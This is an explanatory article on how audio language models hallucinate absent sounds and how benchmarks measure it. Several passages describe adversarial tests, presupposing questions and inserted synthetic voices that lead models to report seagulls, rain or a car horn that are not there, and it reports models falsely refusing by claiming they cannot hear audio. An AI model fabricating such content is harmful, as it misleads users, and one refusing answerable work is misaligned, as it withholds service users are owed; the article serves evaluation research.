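# Measuring hallucinated sounds and fabricated audio content in audio language models

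## What a hallucinated sound is and how a model comes to report one

An audio language model takes a recording as well as text and answers in text or speech. Papers often call it a large audio-language model, or LALM. People use these models to transcribe speech, describe scenes and answer questions about music. Sometimes an answer includes a sound, a word or a speaker that is not in the recording. Researchers call this failure audio hallucination, and a sound reported this way is a hallucinated sound.

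In *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a clip of ocean waves with no seagulls in it. The model correctly answered no when they asked whether seagulls were audible, but it described seagulls when they asked how far away the seagulls seemed to be. The first question is an absent-sound question, a yes-or-no question about a sound that is not in the recording. The second is a presupposing question because its wording implies that seagulls are present, so a correct answer has to reject that premise.

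### From the recording to the answer

Developers either train an audio language model from scratch or add audio to a text language model, as Yang, Ho and Lee (2025) explain in *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models*. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, which connects an audio encoder, an adapter and a language model in sequence. The encoder turns the sound wave into a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise short stretches of the recording. The adapter converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the converted recording with the question and writes an answer.

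Many of the encoders come from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio pairs a Whisper encoder with a text model of about seven billion parameters, and NVIDIA's Audio Flamingo 3 uses an encoder derived from Whisper. Kimi-Audio feeds its language model both continuous acoustic features and a stream of discrete tokens. In all of these systems the language model receives more than a transcript, so it can in principle answer questions about tone of voice, traffic noise or birdsong.

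The language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Call the recording a, the question q, and the tokens written so far y_<t. The model gives every possible next token y_t a probability:

p(y_t | a, q, y_<t)

It picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the answer and repeats the calculation. Only one of the three things to the right of the bar is the recording. The other two are text, and a language model has learned a great deal about which text follows which. Take the recording away and what remains is

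p(y_t | q, y_<t)

This is the language prior: what the model would expect or answer from the text and its training alone. Bayes' rule connects the two expressions:

p(y_t | a, q, y_<t) = p(y_t | q, y_<t) × p(a | y_t, q, y_<t) / p(a | q, y_<t)

The fraction on the right compares how well the recording fits the token with how well it fits the text so far. This fraction is multiplied by the prior, so a strong enough prior can outweigh the evidence from the recording.

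To see how the seagull case could arise, suppose the recording favours "no seagulls" by 10 to 1 (the numbers here are invented). A plain yes-or-no question leaves the prior roughly even, so the model answers no. But in ordinary text, a question about how far away something is nearly always gets a distance in reply. If the prior favours such a reply by 50 to 1, the evidence against seagulls only lowers the odds to 5 to 1 in favour of giving a distance, and the model describes the birds.

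This is an idealisation, because training does not force a network to obey Bayes' rule when the recording is removed, and a model trained on few such inputs may behave oddly. Researchers still estimate the prior by running the model on the text alone. The prior is also useful, since it makes the answer grammatical and helps the model settle on the likely word when a speaker mumbles.

The order of training partly explains why models report sounds that aren't in a recording. Seth and colleagues describe a common method in which developers train the audio encoder and the text component separately and then join them, so the model has learned what text to expect before it processes any sound. In *AHA*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) add that training can reward plausible wording over fidelity to the recording.

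Earlier text also affects what a model reports. In another case from Seth and colleagues, a voice at the start of a music clip wonders aloud about a car horn, though the clip contains none. Gemini 3 Pro's description of the clip included a loud, wailing "horn" over the band. The model was then asked when the car horn appears, and it answered 0:08 to 0:12. The horn was already in the model's own earlier text, and a precise time was a natural continuation.

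A model can still answer wrongly when its prior is weak, because the encoder may lose a faint sound or blur two similar ones. The seagull case looks different because, in the usual design, the encoder processes the recording without regard to the question, so the language model has the same acoustic information both times. Still, a single correct "no" is weak evidence that the encoder preserved the relevant information, since a model that tends to answer "no" would have given the same answer.

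### Inventing, mislabelling, missing, and getting the world wrong

A single answer can contain several kinds of error. Seth and colleagues give an example from Audio Flamingo 3 on their project page. In the clip, an aircraft engine runs and then slows down while pieces of plastic click and clank. They had added a synthetic voice at the beginning that claims to hear rain. The model listed a motorboat, wind and rain.

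The model invented the rain. Nothing in the clip sounds like rain, and only the voice mentions it. The motorboat is a mislabelled sound, because an engine is humming but the model misidentified the machine. *Noise-Aware In-Context Learning for Hallucination Mitigation in ALLMs* (2026) classifies the first error as a fabricated event and the second as a wrong source or material. *On the Audio Hallucinations in Large Audio-Video Language Models* (2024) has a similar, earlier scheme that sorts errors by whether the object, the action or both are wrong. Under that scheme, the motorboat has the right action, humming, and the wrong object.

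The distinction matters for measurement because simple scoring misses it. If the model lists "motorboat" and the annotators list "aircraft", a program that compares the two lists will count one invented sound and one missed sound, even though the model only confused one engine with another. The remedies also differ. A better encoder might tell the engines apart, but it would do little to stop the model from reporting rain because of something a speaker said.

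Missing a sound is a separate error. The same model described a noisy outdoor work site as a cat meowing and a car driving by, and left out the jackhammer. Papers differ on whether this counts as hallucination. Chen and colleagues include event omission in their list of hallucination types. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026), a paper on speech recognition, treats ordinary omissions as recognition errors and calls them hallucinations only when most of the speech disappears. The narrower usage is more useful here because an omission makes an answer incomplete without adding a sound that wasn't in the recording.

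The remaining kind of error is a false claim about the world that acoustic evidence can't confirm or refute. For example, Soi and colleagues ask a question that describes Alberta as a US state. A model that accepts this description makes a false claim, though it may have processed the recording correctly. A model makes the same kind of error when it says that the song in a clip won an award it never received.

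### Three published definitions

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HalluAudio*, define audio hallucination as a claim by the model that the acoustic evidence does not support. They name three cases:

- fabrication, where the model asserts a sound that does not exist;
- contradiction of evidence, where the answer conflicts with something definite in the recording;
- unjustified affirmative bias, where the model answers yes on little or no evidence.

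The definition includes contradiction, so a wrong "no" can also count as a hallucination. If two speakers talk over each other and the model denies it, the denial contradicts the recording even though the model has not invented a sound. Affirmative bias fits poorly with the other two cases because it only becomes visible over many questions, while a single wrong "yes" about an absent dog is already a fabrication.

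Soi and colleagues count a response as hallucinated if it presents something as fact without support from the relevant evidence. A context hallucination is an unsupported claim about the audio, such as invented rain. A knowledge hallucination is a claim about a related topic that external facts do not support, such as the award. The definition covers everything the model asserts, so a correct "yes" followed by an invented detail still counts as hallucinated. An answer that admits uncertainty is grounded, meaning it claims nothing beyond the evidence.

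In *AHa-Bench*, Cheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) sort hallucinations by source: semantic, acoustic, or a confusion of the two. (This benchmark is separate from the AHA of Seth and colleagues, a suite of attacks, and the AHA of Chen and colleagues, a training method.) The labels suggest that semantic hallucinations concern meaning, such as the content of speech, and acoustic ones concern the sound itself. The mixed category seems to fit another clip from Seth and colleagues, in which a woman says she can hear a dog barking and the rest is singing. Gemini 3 Pro quoted her sentence correctly but then reported a dog barking throughout the clip. Zhao and colleagues would call this fabrication, and Soi and colleagues a context hallucination, but neither label shows that the reported barking came from her words.

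Those disagreements are about how to classify an error. A more serious one is about whether there is an error at all. Zhao and colleagues gave eleven models a clip with no intelligible speech and asked, "What does the speaker say in the recording?" Several made up a sentence, such as MiMo-Audio's "Thank you for watching!", while Kimi-Audio answered "I don't know."

Zhao and colleagues list Kimi-Audio's reply, "I don't know", among erroneous outputs. The only answer they mark as correct is "There is white noise", from Step-Audio 2 mini. Pengi answered "static" and got no credit, which seems harsh. Marking "I don't know" as an error is hard to reconcile with the definition of hallucination as an unsupported claim, because the reply makes no claim about the recording. Their commentary on the same case also praises models that abstain. Elsewhere, however, they treat false refusals, where a model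 declines a question it could have answered, as a separate mode of hallucination.

Under Soi and colleagues' rules, the same answer, "I don't know", is grounded. They discuss a similar case, in which a question about violin technique accompanies a solo piano clip, and accept a reply that the model cannot identify a technique. Cheng and colleagues' categories cover only where a hallucination comes from, so whether an answer is a hallucination depends on their scoring. According to Soi and colleagues, that scoring uses a language model to sort each reply into yes, no or unknown and compare it with a reference label. If the question had been whether anybody speaks, and the reference label had been "no", "I don't know" would not have matched.

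So two benchmarks can give different hallucination rates to a model whose behaviour has not changed, and the stricter marking will penalise a cautious model most. Some definitions are also hard to apply because they name a cause. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* defines hallucination as a failure in which expectations from language or from the task override the acoustic evidence. *Noise-Aware In-Context Learning for Hallucination Mitigation in ALLMs* lists "prior-driven" hallucination alongside fabricated events, although an invented sound could easily be both. An answer and a label are enough to show that a model reported rain that was not there, but establishing why takes experiments that change the recording, the question or the model.

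### Why absence is harder to establish than presence

Audio Flamingo 3 also listed wind for the aircraft clip. The reference description does not mention wind, so it is unclear whether to count it as a hallucination. The model may have invented it, or the recording may contain wind that the people who described the clip left out because they were more interested in the aircraft.

A single clear bark proves that a dog is present, but somebody has to listen to the whole clip with dogs in mind to establish that there is none, and most datasets do not record that kind of listening. Soi and colleagues rely on captions that people wrote for short clips and on descriptions by the users who uploaded the sounds. These texts list what somebody noticed and thought worth writing down, so a listed sound is very probably in the clip, but an unlisted one may be there too. Soi and colleagues acknowledge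 this limitation, since their automatic judge reads the description and does not receive the audio.

A small calculation shows where the problem bites. Let π be the probability that a given sound occurs in a clip of a given type, and m the probability that the annotators leave it out when it does occur. Assume that they never list a sound that is absent. Then the probability that an unlisted sound is present after all is

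πm / (πm + 1 − π)

If m is one half, the result for a sound that is unlikely in the scene, with π at 1%, is about 0.5%, which is negligible. For a sound that often occurs there, with π at 30%, it is about 18%. A model that answered every question correctly would therefore appear to hallucinate on about 18% of the questions about plausible sounds.

The figures are made up, but the direction of the effect is real. Seth and colleagues use plausible absent sounds, such as a dog barking in an outdoor scene, to test how far a model relies on its language prior. They use random absent sounds, such as beeping in a nature recording, to test for a more basic failure to use the audio. Plausible sounds test the prior better because they often occur in such scenes, but for the same reason they are more likely to be wrongly labelled absent. Label errors could therefore account for some of any gap in results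 between the two kinds of sound.

More annotators help, since the 18% would fall to about 1.3% if five people wrote captions independently and each had an even chance of leaving the sound out. But their omissions are unlikely to be independent, because a faint gull behind loud surf is easy for everyone to miss. Seth and colleagues use datasets with several captions per clip, and they had Gemini 3 Pro discard clips whose captions conflict, which left about 8,000. This filter can't detect a sound that every annotator left out.

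The more direct remedy is to listen to the clip again after reading the question, since a listener asked about a dog will at least listen for one. Zhao and colleagues had people check each question against its clip, and revised or dropped 4–5% of the candidates because the annotators disagreed.

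## Asking whether an absent sound is present

The simplest test for hallucinated sounds is to ask a model whether a recording contains a sound that is absent from it. Kuan, Huang and Lee (2024) brought this test to audio language models in *Understanding Sounds, Missing the Questions*. They took it from POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* to test models that answer questions about images.

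### How POPE works

Li and colleagues first tried counting the invented objects in image captions, but the count depended heavily on how they worded the request. In captions from LLaVA, an image model, 10.5% of the objects were invented when they asked for "a short caption" and 18.8% when they asked for "a brief description". Yes-or-no questions looked more dependable, and a program can score them without parsing a caption.

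POPE starts with an image and a list of the objects in it. For each listed object, the tester asks a question such as "Is there a chair in the image?", where the correct answer is yes. The tester then asks about an equal number of objects that are not on the list, where the correct answer is no. Because of this even split, a model that always says yes scores 50%, and a model that guesses at random scores 50% on average.

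The difficulty of the test depends on which absent objects the tester picks. Li and colleagues found that roughly half of the objects models invented in captions were among the ten most common in the dataset, and that models also invented objects that often appear alongside those in the image. They therefore chose absent objects in three ways. The same steps work for audio. Suppose a clip has two labels, "dog" and "car". These give two questions with the answer yes, so the tester needs two absent sounds for an equal number of questions with the answer no.

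- **Random:** draw two labels from all those in the dataset except "dog" and "car". The draw might give "sewing machine" and "church bell".
- **Popular:** sort all labels by the number of clips that carry them, skip "dog" and "car", and take the top two that remain. In a dataset full of talk and music, these would be "speech" and "music".
- **Adversarial:** count how often each label shares a clip with "dog" or "car", sort by that count, and take the top two that this clip lacks. These might be "speech" and "car horn".

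An absent sound chosen in the third way is an adversarial negative. "Speech" is on both the popular and adversarial lists, so the two kinds of questions can overlap a good deal.

InstructBLIP, the best image model that Li and colleagues tested, scored 88.7% with random negatives, 81.4% with popular ones and 74.4% with adversarial ones. Researchers still use POPE for images. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) reports the same order of difficulty for LLaVA-1.5, which scored 83.5%, 80.0% and 76.0%.

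### What the scores count

Suppose a model answers yes to questions about 95 of 100 present sounds and 65 of 100 absent ones.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. The model was correct about 95 present and 35 absent sounds, so its accuracy is 130/200, or 65%. The yes rate is the share of questions the model answered "yes", here 160/200, or 80%.

Precision and recall each measure performance on one chosen answer. Kuan and colleagues chose "no" because they want to know how well a model rejects absent sounds. Recall is the share of absent sounds for which the model answered "no", here 35 of 100, or 35%. Precision is the share of its "no" answers that were correct, here 35 of 40, or 87.5%. A model with high precision and low recall rarely answers "no" but is usually right when it does.

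Papers often combine precision and recall into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 50% here. Li and colleagues calculate precision and recall for "yes" instead, which would give an F1 of 73% for the same answers. F1 scores from the image and audio papers are therefore not comparable. For example, a model that always says yes gets 66.7% when F1 is calculated for "yes" and zero when it is calculated for "no".

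When the two halves are equal, accuracy A and yes rate Y are enough to recover the two numbers underneath:

yes to present sounds = A + Y − 50%

yes to absent sounds = Y − A + 50%

In the example, the two shares are 95% and 65%. Papers report different combinations of scores, and converting them back to these two shares makes it easier to see what a model did.

### The first audio results

Kuan and colleagues used AudioCaps, a collection of short clips with human captions and sound labels. They created 15,110 questions about present sounds from the labels, and the same number about absent sounds with each of the three strategies. They tried five wordings, including "Is there a sound of [object]?", "Have you noticed the sound of [object]?" and "Can you detect the sound of [object]?".

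They tested five models: SALMONN in two sizes (7 and 13 billion parameters), LTU-AS, Qwen-Audio and Qwen-Audio-Chat. Qwen-Audio accepts only fixed templates, so it appears in their captioning results but not in the yes-or-no ones. They also built two baselines in which a text model (ChatGPT or LLaMA) answers the question without receiving the recording. It uses a caption of the clip from a specialised model and a Whisper transcript of any speech.

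The models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The table gives percentages for greedy decoding, where a model always takes its most probable next token. Precision and recall refer to the answer "no".

| Model | Accuracy, random | Precision, random | Recall, random | Yes rate, random | Accuracy, adversarial | Recall, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN-13B | 67.6 | 96.6 | 36.6 | 81.1 | 60.4 | 21.3 |
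| SALMONN-7B | 56.0 | 89.9 | 13.4 | 92.5 | 60.3 | 21.3 |
| Qwen-Audio-Chat | 65.0 | 97.0 | 30.5 | 84.3 | 56.0 | 11.8 |
| LTU-AS | 51.7 | 52.0 | 43.9 | 57.8 | 50.1 | 40.6 |
| Captions + ChatGPT | 79.8 | 71.9 | 97.6 | 32.1 | 70.7 | 79.6 |
| Captions + LLaMA | 67.5 | 61.9 | 88.6 | 28.4 | 62.7 | 79.3 |

SALMONN-13B, the most accurate audio language model tested, answered yes for about 99% of the present sounds and 63% of the randomly chosen absent ones. With adversarially chosen absent sounds, the false yes rate rose to 79%, while the rate for present sounds barely changed. Some of that rise could come from label errors, which are more likely for plausible sounds. Zhao and colleagues list the lack of manual verification as one weakness of earlier benchmarks, including this one.

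The order of difficulty also has exceptions. The ChatGPT baseline did worse with popular negatives (66.5%) than with adversarial ones. SALMONN-7B did better with adversarial negatives than with random ones, but I would not rely much on its results.

The model's scores under greedy decoding for popular and adversarial negatives nearly duplicate those of SALMONN-13B. When the model sampled its answers, its accuracy with adversarial negatives was 55.2%, slightly below its accuracy with random negatives, so the row of greedy-decoding scores may contain a copying error.

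The baselines erred in the opposite direction. The ChatGPT baseline answered yes for only 2% of the randomly sampled absent sounds, but also for only 62% of the present ones. A caption mentions a few sounds, and a text model working from the caption alone will tend to treat the rest as absent. Because F1 for "no" rewards this tendency, the baseline's lead over SALMONN-13B is larger in F1 (82.8% against 53.1%) than in accuracy (79.8% against 67.6%).

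Wording made a large difference to the SALMONN models' scores. Across the five versions of the question, the F1 score with random negatives had a standard deviation of 15 points for SALMONN-13B and almost 30 for SALMONN-7B. The ChatGPT baseline varied by less than one point. The SALMONN results cast doubt on part of Li and colleagues' case for POPE, which is that its scores barely change with the wording. Their evidence came from LLaVA, whose F1 for "yes" stayed between 66.7% and 68.7% across four wordings. But LLaVA said yes to at least 95% of the questions in their main test, and a model that always says yes gets 66.7% however the question is worded, so the stability may have come more from LLaVA's tendency to say yes than from the test.

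### Do the models misunderstand the question?

Kuan and colleagues think that the models process the sounds well enough but fail to understand what the question requires. Their main evidence is that, on a measure called ECHO, most of the models invented about as many objects in captions as the specialised captioning model did. If the models can describe a clip, their trouble with yes-or-no questions must come from failing to understand the questions.

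They also tried putting an instruction before the question. "Carefully consider the question before providing your answer" raised the F1 score of SALMONN-13B by 27 points, while an instruction to listen closely raised it by 9. That fits their interpretation, but the results from a second group of instructions conflict with it. "Focus on the given audio and answer the following question" raised SALMONN-13B's score by 17 points, and "Focus on the question and provide the answer" raised it by 13. SALMONN-7B and Qwen-Audio-Chat also gained more from the instruction about the audio. LTU-AS got worse with every instruction.

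The comparison with captions is also weaker than it looks. A model can write a good caption by naming two or three prominent sounds, without ever judging whether the particular sound a tester has in mind is present.

A tendency to answer yes explains the errors more simply. SALMONN-13B answered no for 37% of the random absent sounds and about 1% of the present ones, so its answers did depend on the recording, but it answered no only when the evidence against a sound was strong. If this explanation is right, counteracting the tendency should raise accuracy without changing the question.

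In *Reducing Object Hallucination in Large Audio-Language Models via Audio-Aware Decoding*, Hsu, Chiang and colleagues (2025) in effect ran this experiment on Kuan and colleagues' questions. They used contrastive decoding, which chooses each output token by comparing the model's prediction from the real clip with its prediction from a silent clip of the same length, and favours answers that the real clip makes more likely. With random negatives, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 76.2% and its yes rate fell from 82.6% to 59.6%. By the formulas above, its yes rate fell from 73% to 33% for absent sounds, but only from 92% to 86% for present ones. A stronger setting lowered the overall yes rate to 49.4% but added only half a percentage point of accuracy.

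Chang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *TAD*, penalized "yes" unless the real clip supported that answer sufficiently more than silence did. The same model's score rose from 59.3% to 84.1%. The model evidently had much of the information it needed, which supports half of Kuan and colleagues' conclusion. The other half looks doubtful, because neither method explains the question to the model.

*Does Location Matter?* (Khalooei and Sabokrou, 2026) found that Qwen2-Audio gave "yes" an average probability of about 93% even when the audio was removed altogether. The figure was nearly the same whether or not the sound had been in the original clip. One could still call this a failure to understand the question, if the model treats "Is there a dog?" as a request to agree. In that case, the misunderstanding and a tendency to say "yes" differ only in name and predict much the same answers.

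However, a constant tendency to answer "yes" can't fully explain these errors. It would push the model towards "yes" equally for every absent sound, but SALMONN-13B accepted adversarial negatives more often than random ones. The corrections also failed with adversarial negatives. Chang and colleagues raised Qwen2-Audio's recall for "no" from 22% to 55% in that setting, but accuracy stayed at about 47% because the model also rejected more of the sounds that were present. Hsu and colleagues found the same trade-off.

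The adversarial figures should be treated with some caution, since 47% is worse than guessing. In the published design, all three sets share the same questions about present sounds. Yet Chang and colleagues' scores imply that Qwen2-Audio said yes to 92% of the present sounds in the random set and only about 70% in the adversarial set. Chang and colleagues also count 31,047 adversarial questions, while the original description gives 30,220. The distributed questions may therefore differ from those Kuan and colleagues described, and labelling errors could explain part of the failure.

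### The same question about two recordings

Kuan and Lee (2024), in *Can Large Audio-Language Models Truly Hear?*, designed a follow-up that avoids some of these problems. After evening out the volume, they laid short recordings, such as a bark or a cough, over a background clip from AudioCaps. One version of the clip has two added sounds, and the other has the same two plus a third. The model gets the same question about the third sound with each version, and the right answer is yes for one and no for the other.

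The tester knows which sounds were added to the audio, although the background may contain unlabelled sounds. The question is worded the same way whether the sound is present or absent, so a model relying only on the question and its language prior can't tell the two cases apart.

This presence task has 10,800 questions. A second task has 3,116 questions about the order of sounds, such as whether a dog barks before a car horn sounds. The paired recording has the same two sounds in the opposite order. The third task has 1,614 questions about which source makes which sound. For example, an infant cries and a woman laughs in one recording, the infant laughs and the woman cries in the other, and the model has to say whether an infant is crying.

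Kuan and Lee report accuracy and the share of pairs in which both answers were right. A model that ignores the recording gives the same answer twice and gets no pairs right, while tossing a coin for each answer would get 25%. When asked the plain question, no system reached 25% on any task, and the best results were 16% for presence, 20% for order and 19% for attributes. SALMONN-13B was 59.5% accurate on presence but got only 7% of the pairs right. Qwen2-Audio answered yes to 99% of the order questions.

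Gemini 1.5 Pro, by contrast, answered yes to only 4% of the presence questions. Its F1 for "no" was 67.2%, higher than that of any open audio language model in the comparison but close to the 66.7% that a model would get by always answering no. It got 2% of the pairs right. In some replies, it described itself as a text-based model that could not listen to sounds.

Their remedy, MATCH (Multi-turn And Thoughtful Chain of Hearings), has the model describe the recording first and then answer the question with that description still in the conversation. On the presence task, it raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy from 54.4% to 67.1% and its share of correct pairs from 4% to 25%. This gives some support to Kuan and colleagues' interpretation, since the model used information that it had failed to use when asked directly.

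But part of the effect is again a shift towards "no". For SALMONN-13B, "yes" answers fell from about 77% to 17% for absent sounds, but also from about 96% to 47% for present ones, so accuracy rose by less than six points. On attributes, Qwen2-Audio's F1 rose from 6.5% to 47.0% while its accuracy rose only from 49.2% to 51.6%, so nearly all of the apparent improvement came from answering "no" more often. Relying on a description is also risky, because an invented sound in it can carry over into the answer, as the car horn did for Gemini 3 Pro.

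### Training on absent sounds, and newer models

Captions rarely mention what is missing from a recording, which may be one reason models tend to answer yes. Kuan and Lee (2025), in *Teaching Audio-Aware Large Language Models What Does Not Hear*, tested this by training two versions of a model on equal numbers of examples. One was trained only on descriptions of present sounds, and the other also on lists of absent sounds, which a language model had written from each clip's caption or labels. Including absent sounds raised accuracy from 66.3% to 77.5% and lowered the yes rate from 74.8% to 63.4%. They trained only the adapter between the audio encoder and the language model, leaving the language model itself unchanged.

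*SpotSound* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained models to say when a sound occurs, and its training likewise paired every question about a present sound with one about an absent sound. In a small test of 100 present and 100 absent sounds, Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy rose after this training from 89% to 93% on present sounds and from 76% to 88% on absent ones. The descriptions of absent sounds were not allowed to share any words with those of present sounds, so they were closer to random negatives than to adversarial ones.

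The tendency to answer yes varies widely between models. In October 2026, Khalooei and Sabokrou reported results on the presence task from Kuan and Lee's follow-up. Qwen2-Audio answered yes to 87% of the questions and the newer Qwen2.5-Omni to 89%, but Audio Flamingo 3 to only 11%. Of Audio Flamingo 3's yes answers, 93% were right. But if half of the 10,800 questions concern sounds that are present, as the design implies, its 1,109 correct yes answers cover only about a fifth of that half, and its overall accuracy would be around 60%.

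In Sun and colleagues' test, the same model answered yes for 89% of the present sounds, and Qwen2-Audio's yes rate was only about 51%. A model's tendency to answer yes or no therefore depends on the clips and instructions as well as on the model. Khalooei and Sabokrou had to instruct Audio Flamingo 3 to answer only yes or no, which may have affected its answers.

When Seth and colleagues asked more recent commercial models directly about absent sounds, Gemini 3 Pro accepted 11% of random sounds and 22% of adversarial ones, while GPT 4 Audio accepted 24% and 64%. The rates for random sounds are much lower than most of the 2024 figures, but both models accepted the adversarial sounds, which are plausible but absent, at least twice as often. Audio Flamingo 3 accepted 2% of the random sounds. Since this suite's direct questions concern only absent sounds, a model could get that score by detecting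 sounds accurately or by answering no to nearly every question.

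## What a yes-or-no score mixes together

Suppose two models each answer 65% of a balanced set of questions correctly. One says yes to nearly everything and rejects only the most obviously absent sounds. The other favors neither answer but is worse at telling present sounds from absent ones. A developer would have to fix different things in each. A model may also refuse to answer, or give a response that the scoring program can't read as yes or no. If both count as errors, the score drops for reasons that may have little to do with the recording.

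### Sensitivity and the decision threshold

Psychologists who study perception use signal detection theory to measure the ability to tell signals apart and the habit of saying yes separately. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the theory to language models. The theory assumes that each question gives the listener some evidence for the sound, and that the listener says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence is stronger on average when the sound is present, but the ranges for present and absent sounds overlap, so every threshold produces some errors.

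If the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width for present and absent sounds, two percentages are enough to locate everything. The hit rate H is the share of present sounds that the model accepts, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of absent sounds that it accepts. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. It is 0 when the answers do not depend on whether the sound is there. The number c is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves, and a negative c means the model says yes too readily.

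The invented model from the previous section accepted 95% of the present sounds and 65% of the absent ones. Its d′ is 1.645 − 0.385, or about 1.26, and its c is about −1.0. An unbiased listener with the same d′ would put the threshold at the midpoint and accept 74% of the present sounds and 26% of the absent ones, for an accuracy of about 74% instead of 65% (own calculation). The model's bias toward yes therefore accounts for about 9 of the 35 points it loses, and its limited ability to distinguish present sounds from absent ones accounts for the other 26.

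Real models behave roughly this way. Lee, Jung and Lee (2026), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Multi-Event Audio Grounding in Audio LLMs*, asked four models more than 500,000 yes-or-no questions each, in twelve wordings. Wordings that raised the hit rate usually raised the false-alarm rate too. With "Can you hear a sound of…?", Qwen3-Omni accepted 91.8% of the present sounds and 11.5% of the absent ones. With "Is there any occurrence of…?", it accepted 86.4% and 5.6%. These pairs give d′ values of 2.6 and 2.7, so the wording moved the threshold but left the sensitivity almost unchanged. The same happened with the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, whose false-alarm rate fell from 11.2% to 3.9% between two wordings while d′ stayed at 2.6 (own calculations).

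By contrast, when clips contained five sounds instead of one, hit rates fell by as much as 29 points and false-alarm rates rose by as much as 8. Changing only the threshold would move both rates in the same direction, so the models must have lost sensitivity. Lee and colleagues suggest that complex audio amplifies a bias towards yes, but the falling hit rates are evidence against that.

Studies of text judgments also suggest that the threshold changes with the question. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that attempts to shift the bias acted mainly on the threshold, and attributes the threshold to the model and the prompt together. Sensitivity and threshold don't always change separately, though. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, altered both.

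The formula is also very sensitive to small changes in rates near 0% and 100%. Raising the hit rate from 98.5% to 99.5% adds 0.4 to d′, while raising it from 60% to 61% adds less than 0.03. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) had this problem with hit rates close to 100%, where differences in d′ between models reflected only their false alarms.

Even so, if the equal-width assumption roughly holds, d′ suggests that Hsu and colleagues' correction from the previous section made Qwen2-Audio's answers depend more on the recording, as well as countering its bias toward yes. The correction raised the model's d′ with random negatives from 0.8 to 1.5 (own calculations). At the original d′, even the best threshold would have given only about 65% accuracy, compared with the 76% that the model reached after the correction.

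### Present and random labels in HalluAudio

Zhao and colleagues built HalluAudio from speech in Common Voice, environmental sounds in FSD50K, and three music collections, two of them recordings of the mridangam, a South Indian drum. They report 5,720 questions, although the counts for the 24 tasks add up to 5,917. A program filled question templates with a clip's own labels or with deliberately wrong ones, and two annotators and a senior reviewer then checked the questions. The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. According to the main text, every item went through three rounds of checks, but the appendix describes inspection of selected subsets, so some items may have been checked less than others.

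Besides accuracy, they report the yes rate, the rate of false refusals, the share of errors unrelated to the question, and accuracy split by yes and no. The yes rate is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the correct answers are yes, which they do not report for each task.

Two of the tasks could give a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. The 260 "sound presence" questions ask whether the recording contains a labelled sound, and the 257 "mismatched query" questions ask the same about a random label. The rates are valid only if the right answer is always yes in the first task and always no in the second.

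Judging by the models' scores, nearly all presence questions have the answer yes and nearly all mismatched questions have the answer no, which is close enough for a rough calculation. Qwen2-Audio got 97.60% of the presence questions right but only 11.43% of the mismatched ones. If it did as badly on any presence questions whose answer was no, those questions could make up at most about 3% of the task. The same reasoning with Kimi-Audio's scores shows that at most about 7% of the mismatched questions could have the answer yes.

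The two percentages in the table come from Zhao and colleagues. We calculated d′ and c ourselves, counting every wrong answer to a mismatched question as a yes.

| Model | Sound presence, % right | Mismatched query, % right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 87.97 | 98.17 | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 99.23 | 62.65 | 2.7 | −1.1 |
| MiMo-Audio | 71.54 | 95.33 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 95.35 | 39.84 | 1.4 | −1.0 |
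| Qwen2-Audio | 97.60 | 11.43 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 26.95 | 83.67 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Kimi-Audio | 93.61 | 6.40 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.12 | 78.24 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Pengi | 34.34 | 46.07 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

Kimi-Audio accepted 93.61% of the present sounds and, on this reading, 93.60% of the absent ones. Its answers therefore contained no information about whether the sound was in the clip, yet on the presence questions alone it would rank above Qwen2.5-Omni, the most sensitive model in the table. Qwen2-Audio's d′ of 0.8 is the same as on the AudioCaps questions that Hsu and colleagues used. It accepted 73% of the random absent sounds there and 89% here, so its results on the two tests differ almost entirely because of its threshold for answering yes.

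Accuracy is the wrong measure of whether a question's wording matters, because a lower threshold for answering yes gains points on present sounds and loses them on absent ones. In the study by Lee and colleagues, two wordings would both give Qwen3-Omni about 90% accuracy on a balanced set, although one produced twice as many false alarms as the other. Zhao and colleagues conclude that wording hardly matters in their benchmark, but they base this on accuracy, which changed by between 0.2 and 1.8 points for five models when they paraphrased 1,000 questions.

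### Refusals and replies that a program misreads

A negative d′ would mean that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "yes" more often for absent sounds than for present ones, which is hard to believe. Refusals are an obvious possible explanation. Zhao and colleagues report that the model refused frequently in most tasks. When they asked whether two voices overlap, for example, it replied that it had no access to audio files. Yet the model can process recordings. Sun and colleagues asked it when a described sound occurs, and the interval it gave overlapped the correct one reasonably well for 52% of the queries on one set of short clips.

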